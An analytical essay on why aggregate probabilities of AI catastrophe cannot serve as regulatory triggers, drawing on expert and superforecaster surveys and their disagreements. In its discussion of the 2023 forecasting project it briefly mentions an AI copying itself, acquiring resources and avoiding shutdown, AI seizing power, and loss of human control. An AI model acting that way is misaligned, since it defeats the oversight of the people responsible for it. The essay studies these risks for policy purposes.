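# Why regulators cannot rely on aggregate probability estimates of AI catastrophe

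## What an aggregate probability is, and what a legal trigger needs from a number

An aggregate probability of AI catastrophe is a single number for the chance that AI, by any route, ends humanity or kills a large share of it by a stated date. AI researchers informally call it p(doom). Insiders used the term as shorthand for years before the idea reached a wide public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on social media that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

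Legislators have begun to write laws that impose duties on developers of the most capable AI models. Every such law needs a legal trigger, a condition that, once met, imposes a duty or permits an official to act. For instance, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they average 45 million monthly users in the Union. In principle, an aggregate probability could also serve as a trigger. A statute might require developers to stop training larger models once the chance of catastrophe passes 5%. Whether that could work depends on what the probability measures and what a trigger has to do.

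### Four parts of the number

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a catastrophe probability needs a defined event, a deployment context, a time span, and stated evidence and assumptions. Published figures are easier to compare on four slightly different points: the harm counted, the causes included, the date, and the estimator's assumptions about policy and AI progress.

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Some of these outcomes can occur without the others. AI could kill two billion people and leave survivors who rebuild. Humanity could also lose its say over its own future through slow institutional change, with no mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore treats that possibility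 separately. A 10% probability of mass death would call for different laws from a 10% probability of lost agency.

Estimates vary just as much in which causes they include. One estimator counts only AI systems that escape their operators' control; another adds people who use AI to build a biological weapon; a third adds a war between great powers racing for better AI. Indirect causes are easy to leave out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could help states enforce agreements on AI, takes a probability of doom from survey answers and says that the respondents had probably left out catastrophes such as a war over AI.

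An estimate can depend heavily on its end date. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports on a project in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Only the date differs, yet the upper bound is ten times higher. Dates can also change in retelling. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens ten years to about four.

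Assumptions about policy are the hardest part of an overall probability to see. The estimate already allows for the possibility that governments coordinate and avert the disaster. Without coordination, according to the hardware study, the figure would presumably be higher. A reader's comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, illustrates the problem with an asteroid. If everyone expects a successful deflection, the chance of extinction is close to zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to deflect the asteroid. An analyst can estimate the asteroid risk without human action, but the commenter argues that AI has no clean "do nothing" baseline, because getting a system to do what its operator wants is also part of making a good product. A legal trigger based on the overall probability would therefore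 be circular. Estimators who expected the law to work would report a low probability, and the legal duty would then lapse, removing the reason the probability was low.

An aggregate probability also hides assumptions about progress. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 20% chance of causing disaster if it does, gets a total of 10%. So does someone who gives it a 10% chance of arriving but thinks disaster would then be certain. They disagree about both how likely dangerous AI is to arrive and how likely it is to cause disaster, which a regulator would want to know. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and that each figure reflects the estimator's views on timelines, how hard it is to make AI pursue its intended goals, and how well institutions will cope. Until someone specifies all four parts, a reader learns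 little from "10%" except that the speaker is worried.

### Attention, cost-benefit analysis and triggers

Sometimes a speaker gives a probability only to convey worry. Harford lists grabbing attention and building a reputation among the ordinary purposes of forecasting, along with helping people decide. A number meant to draw attention only has to be large enough to alarm people, so the error around it hardly matters. Even then, listeners can fail to understand what the speaker means by it. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

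Cost-benefit analysis needs a more accurate estimate. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) gives the example that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected saving would be over eight million lives, or one thousandth of the world's population. The saving is proportional to the reduction in risk, so if the true reduction were a tenth as large, the saving would be some 800,000 lives, and a modest research institute might still be worth its budget. An analyst can repeat the calculation across the whole range of estimates to see whether the decision changes, and sometimes it does. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures, so it matters a great deal whether the true risk is 1% or 0.01%.

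Under a legal trigger of 5%, developers can continue at an estimate of 4.9% but must stop at 5.1%. A small error near the limit can therefore reverse the legal outcome, whereas in a cost-benefit analysis it would only make the expected harm larger or smaller. The case against relying on aggregate probabilities in regulation applies only to their use as triggers, so someone could accept all of it and still use p(doom) in a cost-benefit analysis.

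### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two main kinds of limits on AI. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a given harm. The paper's example is a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold limits what an AI system can do, such as give usable instructions for making a biological weapon. Evaluators can test a model for this capability, though imperfectly. To estimate the risk, they would also need to know how many people would try to make such a weapon, how many would succeed and what defences they would meet.

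Koessler and colleagues favor risk thresholds in principle, because regulators ultimately care about harm. But because the risk from a general-purpose technology is so hard to estimate, they recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and to inform decisions, but not to determine those decisions. They expect regulators to rely more on risk thresholds as the estimates improve.

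A limit on the aggregate probability would be a risk threshold covering every route to catastrophe and every AI system in the world. The cybercrime rule concerns only one system, one kind of harm, and an increase over what would have happened anyway.

### What a trigger needs

Several sources already list criteria for a good regulatory metric. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, look for a metric that tracks risk, is easy to measure and hard to circumvent, is available before a company trains or releases a model, and can be checked by outsiders. The research organisation LawAI, commenting in 2025 on a draft policy report for California, asked that legal definitions be risk-tracking, resilient to circumvention, clear and flexible. California's statute, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, directs the department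 to favour definitions that a developer can apply early and simply, and that others can verify. These criteria all concern which companies or models a law covers. A trigger that is itself a probability must meet four requirements.

Competent assessors with the same evidence should reach similar values, because otherwise a company's duties depend on whom the regulator hired. Two auditors counting a platform's users will disagree about bots and duplicate accounts, but their totals will not differ by a factor of a hundred. There is no comparable routine for estimating catastrophic AI risk. *Dark Speculation* (2025) quotes a claim from earlier work that machine learning has no agreed standards for quantifying this risk. Published estimates from informed people differ by orders of magnitude.

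The error should also be small compared with the estimate's distance from the legal limit, which is less demanding than requiring precision. A speed gun that may be wrong by 5 km/h can show that a driver doing 160 in a 100 zone is speeding, but not that a driver doing 102 is. Suppose the limit is 1% and the best estimate is 3%, but the true value could be ten times lower or higher. The plausible range is then 0.3% to 30%, so the estimate cannot settle whether the risk exceeds the limit. With the same tenfold error, an estimate of one in a million would clearly be below it. A very rough aggregate figure could therefore still work if all serious estimates were far from the limit on the same side. A legislature could arrange this by choosing an extreme limit, but the trigger would then always be on or never on.

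The number should also respond to what the regulated party does. Suppose a law sets a 5% limit, and an official panel's estimate rises from 4% to 6% in a year because of a failed treaty, a careless laboratory abroad and a discouraging research result. A company that spent the year improving its safeguards now falls under the duty, and no one can tell from the 6% figure which company or model has to change, or how. If the company halved its own contribution to the danger, the worldwide estimate might move by only a fraction of a point, well within the panel's margin of error. Koessler and colleagues encounter the same difficulty when they ask what a risk threshold should cover. Someone must decide which harms count, over what period, with what causal link to the system, against what baseline, and whether to include competitors' systems in the comparison. Harford retells a related story about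 planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but neglected to ask whether it would take the form of mainframes or laptops. Even with a perfectly accurate forecast, they might not have known what to build.

The objection that a world-level probability does not single out any developer is strongest against duties on particular companies or models. It is weaker against a general emergency power, because some laws bind people over conditions that none of them controls. When a reservoir runs low, for example, a water authority can ban garden hoses for every household, including those that already use little water. A world-level probability might likewise trigger a general slowdown for all developers. But the hose ban works because everyone can read the reservoir's gauge and because using less water visibly helps to refill it.

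A usable number must change with a company's conduct and be hard to manipulate. A company can lower an estimate by making its systems safer, but also by hiring a more optimistic estimator. Koessler and colleagues list the incentive to produce artificially low figures among the arguments against risk thresholds.

Finally, people bound by a legal trigger should be able to challenge the basis for its number. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on this point. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, so a policymaker who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it, which is possible only if the forecaster has explained it first. Their example is a restriction on openly releasing AI models, which would heavily burden people who benefit from those models. They also argue that the state should not restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that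 reasonable people can reject. Applied strictly, that principle would rule out much ordinary precaution about new drugs or chemicals. A trigger only has to meet the weaker requirement that a developer in court has a method, a dataset or a chain of reasoning to challenge. A panel's feeling that the probability is about 6% doesn't meet it.

How strictly these criteria should apply depends on what the trigger sets off. Heim and Koessler propose using cruder measures only for less burdensome and less final requirements, and better measures for more burdensome ones. A number too rough to justify halting a training run might be good enough to justify an inquiry.

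### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Competent people might disagree this widely without anyone making a mistake, because they may be answering different questions. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its faces, and one has a star while two are blank. If you are asked how likely a star is on the next roll, 1/3 is a sensible answer, because one of the three visible faces has a star. If you are asked how confident the evidence entitles you to be that a star will come up, the answer is 1/6, because only one face in six certainly has one. If you are asked how plausible a star is, the answer is 4/6, because up to four faces could have one.

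Suppose a law imposes a duty when the chance of rolling a star exceeds 25%. Three assessors see the same faces, calculate correctly, and report 1/6, 1/3 and 4/6. The duty applies under the second and third estimates but not the first. Showing the assessors the hidden faces would end their disagreement, although the roll would be as random as before.

Risk analysts call the randomness of a die roll aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance of what is on the die's faces epistemic uncertainty. Probability represents the first kind well but the second less well. Lohn argues that the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly epistemic, because the technology does not exist yet, it will interact with societies and governments in poorly understood ways, and there is no history of repeated events to draw on. Break-ins to computer networks, he says, are common enough to yield statistics.

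To keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart, Lohn splits a judgment into three shares that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe happens (C), certainty that it does not (N), and ignorance (I). For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability depends only on the known part:

p = C / (C + N)

For the die this gives 1/3. Under the same formula, two experts can both report 25% while differing greatly in how much they regard as unknown. One may hold C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 with no ignorance, and so regard catastrophe as a well-understood one-in-four chance. The other may hold C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 and regard the remaining 0.996 as unknown. The plausibility of catastrophe, C plus I, is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second.

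Lohn acknowledges that the experts who supply the shares are still trying to "quantify the unknowable", and that different rules for combining their answers can produce strange and conflicting results. He offers the approach mainly as a better way to think and talk about risk, and only secondarily for accuracy. It also does not solve the problem of setting a legal trigger. A legislature that used it in place of probability would have to choose between a low number that might never reach the limit and a high one that might always exceed it.

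### The argument in steps

The case against aggregate probabilities as triggers can now be put in order.

1. A number is fit to switch a legal duty on or off only if competent assessors reach similar values for it, its error is small beside the distance to the limit, it responds to what the regulated party does, and that party can challenge its basis.
2. Informed people give aggregate probabilities that lie far apart, and the wording of the question and the method of pooling the answers move the result further.
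3. Past events, forecasting records and formal models do not shrink the error enough to place the number reliably on one side of any limit a legislature would plausibly choose.
4. A world-level number barely moves with the conduct of one developer and does not show which company or model must change.
5. The number rests largely on personal judgment, which a developer has little means to test or rebut.
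6. Therefore regulators should not make an aggregate probability the condition that switches a legal duty on or off.

Premises 2, 3 and 5 are claims about the present state of knowledge, and better evidence could overturn them. Premise 4 is about what kind of number an aggregate probability is, so better forecasting would not fix the problem it identifies. However, the reservoir case shows that premise 4 is a weaker argument against a general emergency power.

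These steps do not imply that the danger is small. A number can fail as a trigger even when the catastrophe is a real possibility, and Lohn expects that an honest account of ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly high plausibility figures and push governments towards stronger action. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, say that governments should reject policies that restrict AI development. Another commenter on their essay objects that forecasts too poor to show that restrictions are needed cannot show that they are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in effect that whoever wants to limit freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a principle about the use of state power, and a reader who does not share it can accept every premise above and still favour strict rules, provided that something other than p(doom) triggers them.

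## How far informed people disagree

The case against using aggregate probabilities as triggers depends first on how much informed people's estimates differ. The newest evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and which answers new forecasting questions about AI roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. The organisers sought out the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, so the panel is a fair stand-in for the advisers a regulator would hire. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical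 forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored.

### The 2026 panel

The panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of that period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports median expert answers of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The survey also asked for these probabilities under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the medians for both scenarios.

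| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the same survey, changing only the assumption about the next four years from slow to rapid progress made the same experts' median estimate five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. In 2025 the average expert on the panel considered both scenarios plausible, giving the rapid one a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

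In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to push governments into adopting protective rules first. Their low probabilities therefore already assume regulation, which would make it circular to base a law on them.

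Experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about a smaller event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's median was 35%. Experts and superforecasters both expected that, if such an event happens, there is a 50% chance it will happen by 2035 and a 25% chance it will happen by 2031. They thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. A legislature could find something near a consensus on this question, but a single bad accident would count as such an event, and the law is supposed to prevent a much larger catastrophe.

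Another panel gave much higher figures for harm on a comparable financial scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the 24, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10%, with a catastrophe defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Longitudinal Panel's medians were a 62% chance of a harmful event by 2050 and, if one occurs, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying them gives roughly 15% for AI events of every kind together. Eighteen risks of 10% each would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent. They surely are not, and one disaster could count under several headings, so the second panel's implied total might be far lower. Differences in the questions also account for some of the gap. Still, a regulator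 who commissioned both studies in the spring of 2026 would have received two very different impressions of the next four years.

AI forecasters also disagree. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts from four leading AI models for roughly the same catastrophe the human experts had considered. The median forecast was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times the experts' figure. (The institute updates the forecasts regularly, which may be why Harford reported a figure under 5% for 2050.) The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, even though companies had built the models in similar ways from much the same text.

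Insiders who speak publicly can be much further from the panel's median. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is over five times as high, even though it is for the death of everyone within a decade.

### How much of the variation lies between experts

A median hides how widely the answers scatter around it. Murphy and colleagues measured the scatter in the panel's first three surveys by separating the uncertainty within each expert's forecast from the disagreement between experts. An expert who is unsure what share of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030 can give a wide range. Experts also differ in where they centre their ranges. The usual way to combine these in statistics is:

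total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

Suppose one expert expects 10% of work hours and another expects 20%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 25, and the variance between the two central forecasts is also 25, so each accounts for half of the total. The panel's results were close to this, with uncertainty within experts making up 49% of the variation and disagreement between them 51%. Replacing one expert with another therefore changes a forecast by roughly as much as a typical expert's own stated uncertainty.

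The experts disagreed widely on some questions. A quarter of them thought that AI-discovered drugs would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average, and experts as a whole mostly agreed with superforecasters. Most of the disagreement was within each profession, so a legislature could not remove it by specifying which profession to ask.

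The 51% figure comes from questions about AI progress and adoption, and it may not apply to catastrophe. Separating disagreement from ignorance, as Lohn does, also requires each forecaster to give a range. Forecasters usually give the probability of catastrophe as a single number, which doesn't show how unsure each of them is, so a regulator sees only the differences between people.

### The persuasion tournament and its sequel

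The Longitudinal Panel collects forecasts without trying to bring its members into agreement, but an earlier project did try. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a contest from June to October 2022 on risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, so every participant had a reason to try to persuade the others.

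Domain experts and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to persuade each other, but their forecasts hardly converged. The median expert ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. Individual forecasts differed much more than the medians. Across both groups, excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, a ratio of nearly 400,000. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

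Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the participants had not engaged with the arguments. Many had never encountered the case for AI extinction, and they had a dozen other topics to cover. The institute's follow-up, in April and May 2023, was designed partly to test that suspicion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people worked on AI alone for eight weeks. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI, whom the organisers found through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

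Rosenberg and colleagues asked concerned and sceptical participants how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction or a collapse so deep that, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people remain or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. At the start, the median estimate was 25% among concerned participants and 0.10% among sceptics. Eight weeks later, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and the ratio between them had fallen from 250 to about 170. The debate did not account for all of this change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI after the release of GPT-4.

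Misunderstanding does not explain the result well, since each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately. The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair with one person from each camp, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

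An imaginary case illustrates how informative the best questions were. A concerned person starts with an estimate of 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of being answered "yes". A "yes" lowers the estimate to about 6%, and a "no" raises it to about 30%. A sceptic starts at 1% and finds a different question, also with a 20% chance of a "yes", which raises the estimate to 3.4%, while a "no" lowers it to 0.4%. If the legal limit were 1%, the answer would decide whether the sceptic's estimate exceeded it, but the concerned person's estimate would exceed it either way. The questions that mattered most to each camp were also largely different, so much of the evidence that would change one camp's estimates would not change the other's. Concerned participants watched research on making AI systems pursue their intended goals, whereas sceptics looked for evidence of new lethal technologies or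 an AI actually seizing power in a harmful way.

The two sides nearly agreed about the longer term. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely a wider group of bad outcomes was over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median estimate was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the concerned at 88% and the sceptics at 90%. They differed over when humans would stop being the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

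That near-agreement helps to explain the quarrel, but a regulator can't do much with it. If the limit on the thousand-year risk were, say, 20%, both camps would conclude that AI exceeds it. But the sceptics spread most of their probability over centuries in which no present company or model will exist, so their 30% is almost no help in deciding whether to halt a training run this year. The figure also combines extinction with lasting unhappiness, two outcomes that a legislature would probably treat differently.

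### How the choice of panel decides the law

Suppose a statute forbids companies to train larger models while the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is above 1%, and leaves the estimate to a panel of advisers. The domain experts from the 2022 tournament would put the chance at 3%, which would stop training, while the superforecasters would put it at 0.38%, which would let it continue. Both groups had spent four months on the same questions and had read each other's arguments. The estimates from the 2023 camps, 20% and 0.12% for a slightly broader event, also fall on opposite sides of the limit.

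When a panel includes both concerned members and sceptics, the decision shifts to whoever appoints them. Suppose a ban applies whenever the median estimate of 21 advisers is above 1%, and every concerned member is above that limit while every sceptic is below it. With eleven concerned members and ten sceptics, the ban applies. A minister who replaces one concerned member with a sceptic lifts it for the whole industry, although nothing about AI has changed. A court would struggle to find fault with the appointment, since both people are well qualified.

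The legislature could write the composition of the panel into the statute. That would stop a minister from tampering with it, but the legislature would be deciding the verdict in advance by choosing how to allocate the seats. It could also avoid the division between camps by using the Longitudinal Panel, whose organisers did not recruit for disagreement. Suppose the law set its limit at a 5% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. The experts' 2026 median is exactly 5%. It would be 2% if they expected slow progress and 10% if they expected rapid progress, so the ban would depend on a forecast of AI capabilities about which the panel is divided.

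### What disagreement proves

None of this shows that every estimate is wrong, since when two people disagree, one of them may know better. That is a serious possibility in the debate about extinction, because the disagreement is largely about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public debates about AI into their premises, traces the extinction dispute to questions of cause and prediction rather than to different values. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, disagrees with the other side partly over whether a large population of well-behaved AI systems could make the failures of a bad one recoverable.

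Forecasts of the speed of AI progress can already be compared with events, and some groups have been closer than others. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked several groups' forecasts against what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

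That record gives a regulator reason to move only modestly toward the more worried side. It is some reason to expect faster progress, and the panel's answers imply that faster progress means more danger. But learning that progress will be rapid only doubles the median expert's estimate for 2100, from 5% to 10%, while the camps of 2023 differed by a factor of 170. Those camps already agreed that AI would surpass people at most mental work this century, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI abilities was not among the questions that divided them most. A sceptic could concede every point about the speed of progress and still doubt that an AI would develop goals that lead to extinction, or that it could kill everyone if it did.

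A legal trigger is hard to base on these estimates because it is difficult to tell, before the event, which side is right. A court can often choose between two experts who value the same company at £10 million and £20 million, because it can inspect their accounts and their assumptions about growth. The camps of 2023 examined each other's reasoning for weeks, and their estimates changed little. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining gap to differences in general outlook, and a judge has no dataset for choosing between these. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents when humans arrived and were readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

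The estimates also seem to depend on more than the evidence about AI. In both camps, one of the most informative things a participant could learn about the future was whether their peers had changed their minds. This may be sensible, since people whose judgment you trust rarely change their minds without a reason, and Rosenberg and colleagues think this is the more likely explanation. But it means the 22 estimates are not fully independent, so a regulator who doubled the size of one camp would learn less than they would from the same number of independent estimates.

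The experiment has limits as evidence that such estimates are unreliable. The organisers chose the two camps because they disagreed strongly, so a factor of 170 overstates the distance between ordinary panels. People known for a firm position may also be unusually hard to persuade. The 2022 tournament, with its eightfold gap, better indicates what would happen if a government consulted specialists one year and general forecasters the next. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on both projects, defends a more modest use of such numbers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he allows that the two groups "might both be wrong" and presents their estimates as a common starting point from which people can explain why they are more or less worried, and an eightfold gap does not prevent that use.

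Another objection is that the disagreement may not matter, because even the low estimates are high enough to justify action. Several sceptics in the 2023 project said so. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance. Engineers and doctors would not accept a product with a one-in-a-thousand (0.1%) chance of killing everybody, and the median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is slightly higher than that.

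A legislature persuaded by this could set the limit at 0.1% by 2100. The medians of both groups in the tournament and both camps in the sequel would then exceed it, so the choice among those four panels would no longer affect the outcome. The margin is thin for the 2023 sceptics, half of whom estimated 0.12% or less, and individual advisers with estimates near one in a million would still be far below the limit. If every respectable panel did exceed it, the duty would always apply. A legislature that wants that result can impose the duty outright, citing the panels' agreement, without also requiring an official probability that would only give companies something to challenge in court.

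The objection therefore justifies acting on low probabilities, but the argument about triggers still holds over a narrower range. If the limit for extinction by 2100 were set between 0.38% and 3%, the estimates of the two groups in the tournament would fall on opposite sides of it, even though nobody selected either group for its opinions about AI. If the legislature is willing to consult panels like those of 2023, the disputed range for a slightly broader definition of catastrophe runs from 0.12% to 20%, which includes limits of 1%, 5% and 10%.

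## How wording and pooling change the number

Replacing the advisers can reverse a legal outcome, and so can asking the same advisers a reworded question or combining their answers with a different formula.

### One group of people, two wordings

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also put its questions to 912 college graduates recruited online. When asked for percentages, the median graduate gave a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls wondering at first whether the organisers had learned anything from asking the experts.

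The organisers then asked the same group again, this time listing ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and requesting answers in the form "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The list contained no information about AI, yet the graduates' first estimate of the AI risk was 600,000 times their second. If the legal limit were 1%, the first estimate would be twice the limit and the second would be 1/300,000 of it.

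Karger is cautious about the lower figure. When the organisers ran another survey without the rarest examples, several respondents picked the lowest probability still on the list. They may have had a poor sense of small numbers, or only meant that the risk was tiny. Either way, the figure of 1 in 30 million partly depends on which examples were listed. The 2% figure may have a similar flaw, since people asked for a percentage tend to think of whole numbers. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered more.

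Examples can make an estimate more accurate. Karger asked his interviewer for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning deaths, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. One exchange is weak evidence, but researchers could test different wordings on rare events with known frequencies and keep the one that produces the most accurate answers. Karger's colleagues have begun such experiments. He admits it is hard to know how far lessons from lightning, which kills people every year, apply to an event that has never happened.

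At the time of the interview, the organisers had not tried the second wording on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities and whose answers may change much less with the wording. Paying people for accuracy would not necessarily make their answers more stable. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) finds that the design of a question suggests an uninformative default answer, and that people report beliefs closer to that default even when the rewards should make honest reporting the best policy. The effect appears in laboratory tasks, sports betting and official surveys of inflation expectations.

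### What wording does to specialists

Better evidence about specialists comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 respondents. The answers are too old to show what researchers think now, but they still show the effect of wording, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question.

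Nearly every respondent answered two relevant questions. For the first, they supposed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. For the second, they answered one of three versions of a question about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

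| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect is extremely bad, for example extinction | 5% | 9% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. Yet the median for loss of control was twice as high, and the mean was about three percentage points higher. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. If most people answer in round numbers, the jump in the median also overstates the difference. But the groups were large and random, and the smaller 2022 survey produced the same ordering. Naming a mechanism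 probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

The 9% mean in the last row of the table is also surprisingly low. "Extremely bad" sounds broader than extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumed that highly capable AI would arrive, which should raise the estimate. The mean may be low because respondents had to divide 100% among several outcomes.

Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, and they are, compared with the graduates' factor of 600,000. The median researcher's estimate would exceed a legal limit of 1% under any of these wordings, but it would exceed a limit of 7% only if the question mentioned control.

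Wording had larger effects on dates, which matter to any estimate with a deadline. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by certain years, and the other half for the year in which that chance would reach certain levels. The chance reached 50% in 34 years according to the first group and in 17 years according to the second. Asking when machines could take over every occupation, rather than every task, moved the combined 50% date from 2047 to 2116. The occupation and task questions differed in other ways, so wording may not explain the whole 69-year gap.

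The survey was also criticized because only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Headlines in January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and critical responses included Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A common suspicion is that worried researchers were more willing to answer. In 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI had the same 5% median as everyone else. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond but gave higher estimates, so their lower response rate may have reduced the result. These checks make it unlikely that a few alarmed respondents produced the 5%, but they cannot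 rule out a smaller bias.

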